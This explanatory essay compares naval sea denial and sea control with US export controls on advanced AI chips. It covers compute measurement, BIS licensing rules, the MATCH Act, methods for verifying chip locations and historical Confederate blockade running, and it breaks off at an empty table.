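# Withholding frontier computing power from rivals compared with governing how it is used

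## What is the difference between denying an opponent a domain and controlling it?

Compute is the AI industry's word for computing power. Developers need a great deal of it to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers using huge quantities of text and other data. They need more for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. Most compute comes from specialised AI chips, and few firms can supply the fastest ones. The American company Nvidia designs the largest share, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them using machines from the Dutch company ASML. A stage of supply is a chokepoint when so few firms or states control it that they can refuse access or attach conditions to it. Since October 2022 the United States has used its hold on this chokepoint to restrict the supply of the fastest AI chips to China.

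Denial means that a government prevents a rival from obtaining or using computing power, without governing what anyone does with it. Control means setting conditions on how someone uses computing power and being able to detect and respond to breaches. For example, a supplier might rent out chips on condition that nobody uses them to design weapons, and enforce this by logging what runs on them and cutting off customers who break the terms.

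Naval strategists make a similar distinction. Sea denial means stopping an enemy from using an area of sea. Sea control means doing that and also being able to use the area oneself. Denial generally takes fewer ships and less money. If the same held for chips, a government that could not police how a rival uses computing power might still be able to keep chips from it. Whether it holds depends on why denial is cheaper at sea, and the reasons are fairly specific.

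### What a navy can win

*Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* (1911), by the British historian Julian Corbett, starts from the fact that nobody can own the sea. An army that conquers a province can keep outsiders out and live off the land. A fleet can do neither, because neutral ships keep sailing through and the open sea doesn't provide food. For Corbett, command of the sea therefore means only control of communications, which is the ability to move one's own goods and troops by sea and stop the enemy from moving theirs. A navy enforces this control by capturing ships and cargoes. Corbett regarded capture as a penalty for using a forbidden route, more like the legal seizure of property than a battle.

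Corbett also argued that the normal condition in war is "not a commanded sea, but an uncommanded sea", contrary to the common belief that when one side loses command the other gains it. Keeping the enemy from taking command is therefore an aim in its own right, and a navy can achieve it with no prospect of gaining command itself. Corbett's example is Japan, which began shipping its army overseas against Russia in 1904 with a hostile fleet still in the same waters. Japan could not be sure of securing the crossing, but it could be fairly sure of preventing the Russians from controlling it and judged that to be enough.

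Command is never complete either. In 1759 the British admiral Edward Hawke destroyed French sea power at Quiberon Bay, yet raiders afterwards took a British transport between Cork and Portsmouth and a large merchant ship within sight of the English coast. Corbett did not count these losses as a failure of command, because he judged command by whether the enemy could interfere enough to affect the outcome of the war, and whether the enemy's own trade had become too hazardous to matter strategically. The same test suits chips. Whether a policy of withholding them has worked depends on how much smuggled processors change what the rival can do, not just on how many there are.

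Submarines and aircraft made even this qualified kind of command harder to get. In *Missions of the U.S. Navy*, Vice Admiral Stansfield Turner (1974) explained the terms the US Navy had adopted in response. The older phrase, "control of the sea", came from the American strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan and meant using a superior battle fleet to move freely while shutting the enemy out entirely. Turner thought that technology had made this unrealistic by 1945. A navy could hardly keep enemy submarines out of the ocean, and in some waters enemy aircraft would inflict ruinous losses on its own forces. The newer term, "sea control", was deliberately narrower and meant control of limited areas for limited periods.

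Turner defined sea control as both "denying an enemy the right to use some seas at some times" and asserting one's own right to do so. A navy divides its effort between the two according to the war it is fighting. To reinforce Europe across the North Atlantic, the United States would have put most of its effort into protecting its own convoys. In Vietnam nobody challenged its ships, so the effort went into denial. Turner's example, in the text reprinted in Hattendorf's *U.S. Naval Strategy in the 1970s* (2007), is the attempt to close the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong.

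Turner then listed four ways of going about it. A navy can block enemy ships in port, which he called a most economical method. It can also wait for them at a geographical bottleneck, search the open ocean for those that get out, or stay close to its own convoys and fight any attackers. A chip supplier has rough counterparts: refusing the sale, holding a stage of manufacture that everybody needs, hunting for diverted chips, and watching the data centre where the chips run. Turner cautioned that blockades wear an opponent down over time and that none is completely successful. In the version the U.S. Naval Institute printed in December 1974, he adds that "ingenious man has usually found ways to circumvent blockades".

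Turner's scheme makes denial one half of control, which encourages people to treat the two as the same thing seen from opposite sides. The naval theorist Milan Vego objected to that habit in a 2013 piece for the U.S. Naval Institute. A navy that controls an area also denies it to the enemy, but Vego argued that gaining control, a positive aim, and preventing the enemy from gaining it, a negative one, call for considerably different methods. In his account, a navy must obtain control, maintain it, and then exercise it, for example by landing troops or blockading the enemy's trade. Denial leaves out most of this. Vego classed it as a strategically defensive aim and the main objective of the weaker side, though he allowed that a stronger navy may fall back on it after heavy losses or when it has too many seas to cover.

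British doctrine now separates the two as well. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Maritime Power* describes sea control as "just enough control, for just long enough, over just enough area" for the task at hand, and sea denial as keeping an adversary from controlling an area that one cannot control oneself. Vego defines denial as taking away the adversary's *use* of the sea, in part or in full, whereas the British definition covers only the adversary's control of it. A country might likewise aim to keep a rival from leading in AI, even if the rival has some computing power, or it might aim to keep the rival from having any. The first goal tolerates much more leakage than the second.

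### Why denial is cheap at sea

Controlling the sea takes many ships. In Corbett's account, trade routes are controlled by cruisers, fast and lightly armed ships that must be numerous because the routes are long. An enemy battle fleet could sweep the cruisers away, so they need a battle fleet to protect them, and that fleet needs cruisers of its own as scouts. Nelson, commanding in the Mediterranean, never had enough cruisers for both jobs. France and Spain did not have this difficulty because, Corbett observes, they were content to keep disturbing British control without any real attempt to win it themselves. An enemy fleet could do this even from harbour, because the British had to guard against it as long as it existed, and the ships on guard could not patrol the trade routes.

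Geography can reduce the forces needed either to deny a domain or to control it. In 1905 the Japanese admiral Togo Heihachiro did not have to search the Pacific for the Russian fleet sailing to Vladivostok. The Russians' coal supply left them only one practical route, through the Tsushima Strait, and he waited there. The National Interest's *There's No Such Thing As a Naval "Chokepoint"* (2020) uses the battle to show how a strait reduces the need for scouting, and why that advantage may not last. A chokepoint's value depends on the lack of alternatives to it, and refuelling at sea has since given fleets other routes. Long-range missiles also allow a state to close a strait without holding either shore.

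Modern weapons have widened the gap in cost between denying a domain and controlling it. In a Hoover Institution essay, Admiral James Ellis points to drones costing a few thousand dollars each and calls mines the cheapest and most effective way ever devised to close a strait. The Houthis, a Yemeni militia with almost no navy, cut traffic through the Suez Canal roughly in half by attacking ships in the Red Sea. The warships defending that traffic fired interceptors costing millions of dollars at drones costing about $20,000.

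Jackson (2026), in *The Price of Doubt*, thinks the cost of interceptors matters less than whether shipowners and insurers consider a voyage worth the risk. Even if a destroyer shoots down ninety-nine missiles out of a hundred, the extra premium for a war zone has to cover the one that gets through and the chance of another tomorrow. The attacker can therefore deter shipping with few hits as long as the danger continues, while the defender has to convince owners and insurers that it is over. Coalition warships in the Red Sea intercepted most of what the Houthis fired, but by Jackson's figures container traffic through Suez still fell by about three-quarters and did not recover even during lulls.

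The Strait of Hormuz, the only sea outlet of the Persian Gulf, became a larger case after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. OPIS's *Ship Traffic Through Strait of Hormuz Plunges Amid Conflict* cites figures from the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues warnings to merchant shipping, showing an average of 138 vessels a day before the fighting and two on 5 March. American ships had a near-perfect record against Iranian missiles and drones, as Jackson describes, but ordinary traffic still fell below a tenth of its former volume and stayed there through the spring. Iran did not control the strait either. From mid-April the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, so each side could obstruct the other and neither could use the strait as it wished. A ceasefire led JMIC to issue the notice *Strait of Hormuz Open* (2026) on 20 June, but fighting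 resumed in July. Tan (2026), in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, counted a dozen commodity vessels over a September weekend, and EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) covers early December. Those counts include only ships that broadcast their position. Tan notes that Gulf producers have kept exporting oil in tankers with their transponders off, so real traffic is higher by an amount the counts don't measure. Iran has also tried to control who passes through the strait. It issues transit clearances, lets favoured flags through, and in May created an agency to regulate passage, which The Washington Institute's *Countering Iran's Latest "Smart Control" Gambit in the Strait of Hormuz* interprets as a bid to establish facts on the ground before negotiations.

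### Where the comparison has to bend

A navy seeks sea control for its own ships, whereas steering concerns someone else's conduct. The United States already has plenty of computing power, and an American official who wants to steer is concerned with what a Chinese laboratory, or a Gulf data centre with Chinese customers, does with the chips it buys or rents. Conditional passage is a closer naval comparison. In wartime a warship could stop a neutral merchant ship, inspect its papers and cargo, and let it proceed if the goods were harmless or going to a harmless recipient. Before 1914, the law of naval war classed goods such as food and fuel as conditional contraband, which a navy could seize only if they were going to the enemy's government or forces. In the First World War Britain went further and certified cargoes before they sailed. Iran's clearances are another form of conditional passage.

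Even conditional passage allows only limited steering of how goods are used. Searching a ship reveals its cargo and declared destination, but not who will eventually consume it. This limit is more severe for chip exporters, which is why export lawyers distinguish the end user (who has or rents the chips) from the end use (what they do with them). A licence application can establish the end user reasonably well. The end use is harder to establish because the computing happens inside a building, continues for years, and can change from drug discovery to weapons design between one job and the next. Denial therefore requires a decision at the point of sale and some policing afterwards, while steering requires monitoring the work itself for as long as the chips run.

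That is the best reason to expect denial to be easier, and it depends on where the chips are. Once a chip is in the rival's own building, the supplier can't see what it is used for or shut it off. When the rival rents time on a chip in the supplier's building, the supplier can do both, at least in principle, and steering how the chip is used looks much less demanding. Remote access has no good naval equivalent, since it would be as though the enemy's trade had to travel in the blockader's own ships.

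American chip controls also fail to match sea denial as Vego describes it. He treats denial as the resort of the weaker side and commercial blockade as an exercise of control, which a navy carries out after it has prevailed. Ellis's historical cases fit this description. The Union navy closed the Confederacy's ports and the Royal Navy cut off imperial Germany, and each was much the stronger fleet. The United States and its allies lead in designing and making advanced chips, so when they withhold them they are acting as a blockader does, from a position very different from that of the Houthis. Their aim, a rival without chips, can still be described as denial, but calling it that does not imply that they have the weaker navy's cost advantage.

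That advantage existed because a shipowner off Yemen needs every voyage to succeed, while the attacker needs only an occasional hit. A blockader, by contrast, has to stop most cargoes, because a smuggler can make a living if enough of them arrive. A chip smuggler who loses one shipment in five raises the price and carries on. Uncertainty still deters people with something to lose. A bank, freight company or server manufacturer that fears prosecution will turn down a suspicious order that no inspector would have found, much as an insurer worried about attacks keeps a tanker in port. So a government can expect chip controls to drive respectable companies out of the trade with little effort, but to have much more trouble stopping whoever is left.

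Unlike a weak navy, a strong state gives something up when it practises denial. The Houthis had no Red Sea trade of comparable value to lose. When the United States refuses to sell chips, American firms lose customers and the country forgoes the chance to sell on conditions, so it cannot use the same shipment for both denial and steering. Neutral countries are a further problem. Corbett noted that a belligerent cannot exclude them from the sea as it can from conquered land, and third countries that buy, resell and host chips are in much the same position today.

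Chip controls also differ from a naval blockade in how their effects last. Corbett's weaker side tries to postpone a decision in the hope of building up fresh strength, and a country cut off from foreign chips can do this by learning to make its own. But a country that lives on imported food needs new shipments every month and suffers when a blockade stops them, whereas a chip keeps working for years after it arrives. Tightening the controls does nothing about chips already in the country, so a single bad year of smuggling or a temporary relaxation leaves the rival with equipment that stays useful long after the gap in the controls has closed.

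Finally, the chip controls operate in peacetime. Vego argues that no navy has sea control in peacetime, whatever its doctrine claims. It has only influence, which depends on how others judge its strength and its willingness to act. The chip controls rest on law rather than military force, and on how many of the firms that handle chips either fall under American jurisdiction or cannot risk offending the United States.

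### Counting compute

The grain a blockade withholds is measured in tons. The equivalent measure for chips needs more explanation, because people use "compute" to mean both the speed of the equipment and the amount of work it has done.

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is the arithmetic that neural networks consist of. Its work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one sum or product of two numbers, such as 3.2 × 1.5. Its speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the industry now uses as a standard for comparison, can do at most about 989 trillion (nearly 10^15) operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, it would do about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

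A training run of 10^25 FLOP, large by the standards of 2023, would take one H100 at peak speed more than three hundred years. Ten thousand H100s would take about twelve days. Real clusters spend much of their time moving data between chips, and at a third of peak speed the run would take five weeks. A thousand chips at the same efficiency could finish it in a little under a year. A limit on a rival's stock of chips therefore does not directly limit the models it can train, since a patient developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer.

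Inference uses much less compute at a time than training, but it continues for as long as the model is in use. Language models produce text in tokens, each a short word or part of one. By a common rule of thumb, producing a token takes about two operations for every parameter (adjustable number) the model uses. With 100 billion parameters in use, that makes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token and 2 × 10^14 for a thousand-token answer, or a fifth of a second of one H100's peak output. Fifty billion such answers would use as much compute as the training run. A popular service can produce that many, so a shortage of chips limits how many people and programs a rival can serve as well as what it can train.

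The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A chip can typically do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so without multiplying by length, a chip would appear twice as powerful if its seller quoted its 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed.

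Researchers who estimate how much computing power a country holds usually convert its different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and a thousand H20s count as about 150 H100-equivalents.

| Nvidia chip | Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
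| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 1 |
| B200 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 2.5 |

Peak speed is a convenient common measure, but it is sometimes misleading. During inference, a chip often waits for data from its memory, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, so it is equivalent to much more than 0.15 of an H100 for serving a language model to users. A control based only on TPP would therefore restrict training more than inference, and an estimate of a rival's strength that counts only H100-equivalents would reflect its training capacity better than its inference capacity.

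## How does the United States withhold AI chips?

The main part of an AI chip is the logic die, a piece of silicon about the size of a large postage stamp that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and feed it data, and a dense base layer wires them together. Assembling these parts is called advanced packaging. TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML builds.

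In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine what it would take to enforce an international agreement limiting AI, and they think this concentration makes one part of enforcement feasible. With so few factories, packagers, memory makers and machine builders, governments could track every new chip from fabrication to the building where it runs, and could halt production as a last resort. A country trying to evade these controls would need a secret factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant capable of making frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today.

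But they assessed only technical feasibility and left out law, commerce and national sovereignty, which matter a great deal to the United States because most of the companies at the chokepoint are foreign. Nvidia and Micron are American, but TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. American officials therefore rely on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to goods that foreign companies make with American software or technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. A processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia can need an American licence even though it never enters the United States.

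### Withholding the machines

Refusing to sell chips achieves little in the long run if the rival learns to make its own, so the United States has restricted chipmaking equipment from the start. BIS described its 2022 and 2023 rules as limiting China's ability to "both purchase advanced computing chips and manufacture advanced chips". In December 2024 it went further, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS added eight entries to its list of controlled goods and revised eight more, covering high-bandwidth memory, equipment and related software, and it claimed jurisdiction over more goods made abroad. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the aims regarding China included "impairing its development of an indigenous semiconductor industry".

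Chipmaking equipment is easier to withhold than chips. ASML sells a few hundred lithography machines a year, and the EUV models weigh more than a hundred tonnes, so they would be hard to smuggle, whereas an H100 fits in a suitcase. ASML's own engineers install and maintain the machines, and a buyer could hardly operate one without their help. A government that stops the servicing and the supply of spare parts can weaken a factory that already has its equipment, but it has no comparable way to weaken a data centre that already has its chips.

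The gap has been in deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. They print with light of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, but a factory can draw finer lines by exposing the same layer several times, which adds steps and produces more defective chips. Chinese manufacturers have made AI processors this way. China still provides about a fifth of ASML's net sales, according to a report from Taiwan, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

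Congress is considering a bill to close this gap, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV type, to anyone in China. It would also name five Chinese chipmakers and cut their plants off from foreign equipment and servicing. Senator Kim's office lists them as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. The original bill included a national ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep, narrow channels into silicon, but an amendment removed that ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

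The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they made no progress, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Until now, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains, the United States has tightened its own rules first and given the Netherlands and Japan time to follow.

As of 5 December 2026 the bill was not law. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress was due to vote on before its year-end recess. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, and that the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".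 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the bill could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by a tenth, and a senior European official who said the White House had described it as purely an initiative of Congress.

If a company defies the deadline, the United States' ultimate threat is to cut it off from American technology. Doing this to ASML would also hurt the factories that make Nvidia's chips, because they have no other source of EUV machines. The United States can press ASML hard but would probably stop short of crippling it, so equipment controls still depend a good deal on what the Dutch and Japanese governments will accept.

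### The rules on chip sales

BIS has rewritten its rules on the chips themselves several times, often because buyers or sellers had found a way round the previous version.

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence, which it would normally refuse, to send China any chip that was both fast (equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 or more) and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule narrowly covered Nvidia's A100, which has a TPP of 4,992. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links to other chips. It sold them lawfully in China for about a year.

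The next version, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the test of connection speed. It added a measure of density, TPP divided by the area of the chip, to stop designers escaping the rule by splitting a powerful chip into several smaller ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400. BIS also required licences for exports to more countries through which chips might reach China, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if it was buying for a data centre elsewhere.

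In its last days, the Biden administration tried to regulate the world market for AI chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on 15 January 2025 and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy freely, but China and other countries under US arms embargoes could not. Most other countries each had a quota of 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with extra room for data-centre operators that met security conditions. The quotas withheld computing power, while the security conditions were a modest attempt to govern its use. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the trained numbers) of the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

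A day later BIS issued a rule aimed at factories rather than buyers. A Chinese company can design its own processor, set up a shell company in another country and order the chip from TSMC in the shell company's name. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) or a packager must presume that any advanced logic chip it handles is a restricted data-centre processor. The presumption can be overcome if, for example, the US government has approved the designer, or an approved packager certifies that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

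In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not repeal or replace it. The rule had absorbed some of BIS's earlier requirements and guidance, so exporters could no longer be sure which of them still applied. For example, it was unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence, and for about a year a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia may have been able to buy Nvidia's best chips without one.

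On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance stating that the requirement did apply. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) quotes a BIS spokesperson who called this a clarification of requirements in place since 2023, and an Nvidia official who said the Commerce Department had already told the company so by letter. One anonymous person in the supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap, but that figure is very loose and the true number may never be known. If the spokesperson was right, the controls weakened because some sellers wrongly believed the law had changed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) notes that data centres could keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

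In January 2026, BIS loosened one of its rules for China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case.

The current rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts renting chips to Chinese companies and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company do not need a licence if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, further licence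 requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system.

The rule also makes the foundry presumption harder to overcome, leaving foundries and packagers fewer ways to clear a chip if the designer or its parent is based somewhere that needs a licence for AI chips. When the earlier May guidance came out, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, complained that it did nothing about foundries, which he said no longer had to check that their customers weren't fronts for Chinese companies. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS has sharply cut back a fast track through approved packagers, and that the change has raised concern in South Korea about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms.

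The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two parts that BIS kept: a licence exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips. The second matters more here because it keeps foreign-made chips under American law wherever they are sent. BIS put the rule into force before taking public comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

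### Checking on buyers

A licence rule's effectiveness is limited by what the seller knows about the buyer, and the seller is often several steps away from the buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the usual sales routes. Some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server makers such as Super Micro or Dell, and others through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world.

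Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does with the chips only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. A seller that notices a warning sign, such as an order that doesn't match the buyer's stated needs, must ask questions. It is also not allowed to avoid finding out, for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from saying what the chips are for.

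American export law still applies to chips after they are resold. A foreign reseller that sends them to China breaks that law, and BIS can fine it without anyone else's agreement. To arrest the people responsible, however, the Justice Department has to indict them and get them extradited. Tracing the chips requires the reseller's records and perhaps a visit to its premises, which in practice means cooperation from a foreign government. As a result, the resellers who know where the chips went are much harder to punish than the companies within easy reach of the United States, which are liable only for what they knew.

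The cheapest check is a paperwork audit, in which an auditor takes a sample of chips and compares the licence, invoice and declared end user with shipping records and the receiving warehouse's logs. BIS already has the authority to do this, though Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically the agency does so. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and hide behind layers of companies, and they expect it to catch only evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

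On-site inspections are much stronger. Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with those the company reported to BIS. But they may not know how many chips should be there, because BIS's records show how many chips exporters have shipped to a buyer over time, not how many it has now, and ordinary buyers don't have to keep inventory logs. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, alleging that they had filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers after shipping the real ones to China, and that one of them had posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want the company to submit its representatives' names and credentials beforehand, so that inspectors can check them on arrival, and they advise testing that the equipment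 runs. A video inspection costs less than a visit, but a dishonest company could also fake the video feed.

Another method under discussion is not yet used for export controls. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, which would check them and send them back. An owner who couldn't produce a chip would face an investigation.

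This method needs few requests to detect large-scale diversion. If a company has secretly sold a tenth of its chips, the chance that thirty random requests all land on chips it still has is 0.9 to the power of thirty, or about 4 per cent. BIS would have a 96 per cent chance of catching the company, whether it had bought two thousand chips or two hundred thousand. If only one chip in a hundred were missing, BIS would need about three hundred requests for similar odds.

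Avellar and Grunewald argue that the requests would hardly burden data centres, which already remove faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. This is convincing for a fleet of 100,000 chips, where staff would replace about 450 a year anyway. But a fleet of 2,000 would need only about nine replacements, so thirty requests would be a noticeable nuisance. A chip smuggled into southern China could also be flown to Singapore before the deadline, since the flight takes only about four hours. BIS would also need to create a central registry of chip owners and provide trained staff and secure storage at the receiving posts. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Nvidia is working on software that would help verify a chip's location,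 which could save BIS some of this work.

Shortages of money and staff limit all of these methods. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than double the $191 million BIS had in 2024. That budget would have to cover every kind of civilian technology with military uses, from machine tools to chemicals. By comparison, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a single customer, Megaspeed. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the extra money would be enough, and also point to the agency's outdated technology. They therefore favour methods that exporters or independent auditors could carry out under BIS's supervision without a large increase in government staff. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. If exporters paid for the audits, BIS would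 also need a way to make sure the auditors were not too lenient with them.

### After the sale

When BIS refuses a licence, it stops one seller from supplying one buyer. But Nvidia lawfully sells the same product to many other customers, any of whom can resell it. Keeping chips out of one country therefore requires tracking them in all the others for as long as they are worth smuggling, and every lawful sale adds to that work.

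Nobody currently knows where all the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Most of those owners are presumably legitimate, but a modest number of diverted chips could easily go unnoticed among the 3.4 million. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A thousand smuggled chips would need roughly a tenth of that power and could run in an ordinary commercial building.

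Inspections don't solve this problem, because inspectors go where they already know there should be chips. Avellar and Grunewald compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's early nuclear inspections, which relied heavily on visits to known facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency later began to assess each country using a broader range of information. For chips, that would mean also checking trade records, company ownership and intelligence reports to find buyers who had never declared anything.

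Even when BIS discovers a diversion, it usually can't get the chips back. It can fine the seller, refuse the next order and add the buyer to its Entity List of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods. These penalties do little against a shell company set up to place a single order.

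## How have blockades been evaded in the past?

Smugglers have long used third countries and false papers to evade trade restrictions. Merchants in the Bahamas supplied the Confederacy, importers in Copenhagen supplied imperial Germany, and a Japanese toolmaker supplied the Soviet navy. In each case, officials or later historians counted enough of the traffic to estimate how much got through.

### The Confederacy, 1861–1865

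Abraham Lincoln proclaimed a blockade of the southern coast in April 1861, a week after the American Civil War began. The seceding states, the Confederacy, relied on cotton exports and had little industry, so they needed foreign rifles, powder, iron and cloth. Browning, in *The Union Blockade of the Southern States*, counts ninety warships in the Union navy on paper but only three armed vessels ready for service on the Atlantic coast, against 3,500 miles of shoreline with 189 inlets, harbours and rivers. Nearly 30,000 bales of cotton left Charleston in the first six weeks. In the Gulf of Mexico, more than 400 vessels slipped through the blockade over 1,600 times before the end of the year.

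The Union navy bought almost anything with a steam engine, including ferries and tugs, and built gunboats as fast as it could. Once it had enough ships off the main ports, ordinary merchant ships could no longer get in, and the trade split into two stages. Large freighters carried goods from Britain to neutral Nassau, Bermuda or Havana, where merchants moved them into small, fast steamers for the last few hundred miles. These steamers lay low in the water and showed no lights. Some had funnels that telescoped down to the deck, and crews muffled the paddle wheels with canvas. The passage from Nassau to Wilmington, North Carolina, took about 48 hours. Hetherington and Kower (2011), in *Technological diffusion and the Union blockade*, found that the purpose-built steamers were significantly harder to catch, and that shipowners adopted them faster than industry adopted any innovation of the late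 nineteenth or early twentieth century whose adoption rate has been measured.

When the Union closed one port, blockade runners moved to another. Union forces took the fort guarding Savannah in April 1862. By then a large English steamer, the *Economist*, had reached Charleston, which became the main destination for weapons from Nassau, according to the American Society of Arms Collectors' *Small Arms Deliveries Through Wilmington* (2002). In 1863 Union ironclads entered Charleston's main channel and the trade shifted to Wilmington. Drivers also hauled Texan cotton to Brownsville, and boats ferried it across the Rio Grande to Matamoros in Mexico. Union warships had no right to stop a runner that kept to the Mexican side of the river, according to the Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Between the Lines Trading*.

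Steamers usually got through the Union blockade of the Confederacy, but most were eventually captured or wrecked. Wise (1988), in *Lifeline of the Confederacy*, counted about 1,300 attempts, of which more than 1,000, or roughly 77 per cent, succeeded. In a radio interview transcribed in Hall (2014), *Did the Union Blockade of the South Really Work?*, the naval historian Craig Symonds cited Wise's count of 301 steamers, averaging four passages each, and said that the Union captured or ran aground 282 of them. Symonds called this "roughly three-quarters", but 282 out of 301 is 94 per cent, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Either would be compatible with a high success rate per trip, because a ship that gets through 77 per cent of the time has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving four passages and a 12 per cent chance of surviving eight.

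Steamers made up a minority of the traffic through the Union blockade. Marcus Price, who listed every vessel he could trace, found at least 2,054 attempts on the Carolina coasts and nearly 3,000 in the Gulf, where 83 per cent succeeded. Most of the Gulf successes came in 1861, and small schooners made most of them. *Ships Captured or Destroyed Attempting to Evade the Union Blockade* (Getz, 2022) puts total losses over the war at 1,504 ships and boats.

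How the odds of getting through changed from year to year is much less certain. Citizendium's *Union Blockade* gives a success rate of five in six early in the war and one in two by 1864. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Blockade Running in the Civil War* says the rate fell from two-thirds to less than a quarter. Price's lists don't show such a steep fall for steamers, which did fairly well to the end, though the chances of sailing vessels collapsed. HistoryNet reports that more than 300 ships reached Wilmington in 1864 alone, with about a dozen failures, which is hard to reconcile with Browning's total of about 260 steamer runs there in the whole war.

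Cotton exports are a better guide to how well the blockade was evaded than the number of ships that got through. The economic historian David Surdam estimated how much cotton left by sea, and *Cotton Through the Blockade* reproduces his figures in bales of 400 pounds.

| Year | By steamer | By sailing vessel | Total | Steamers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
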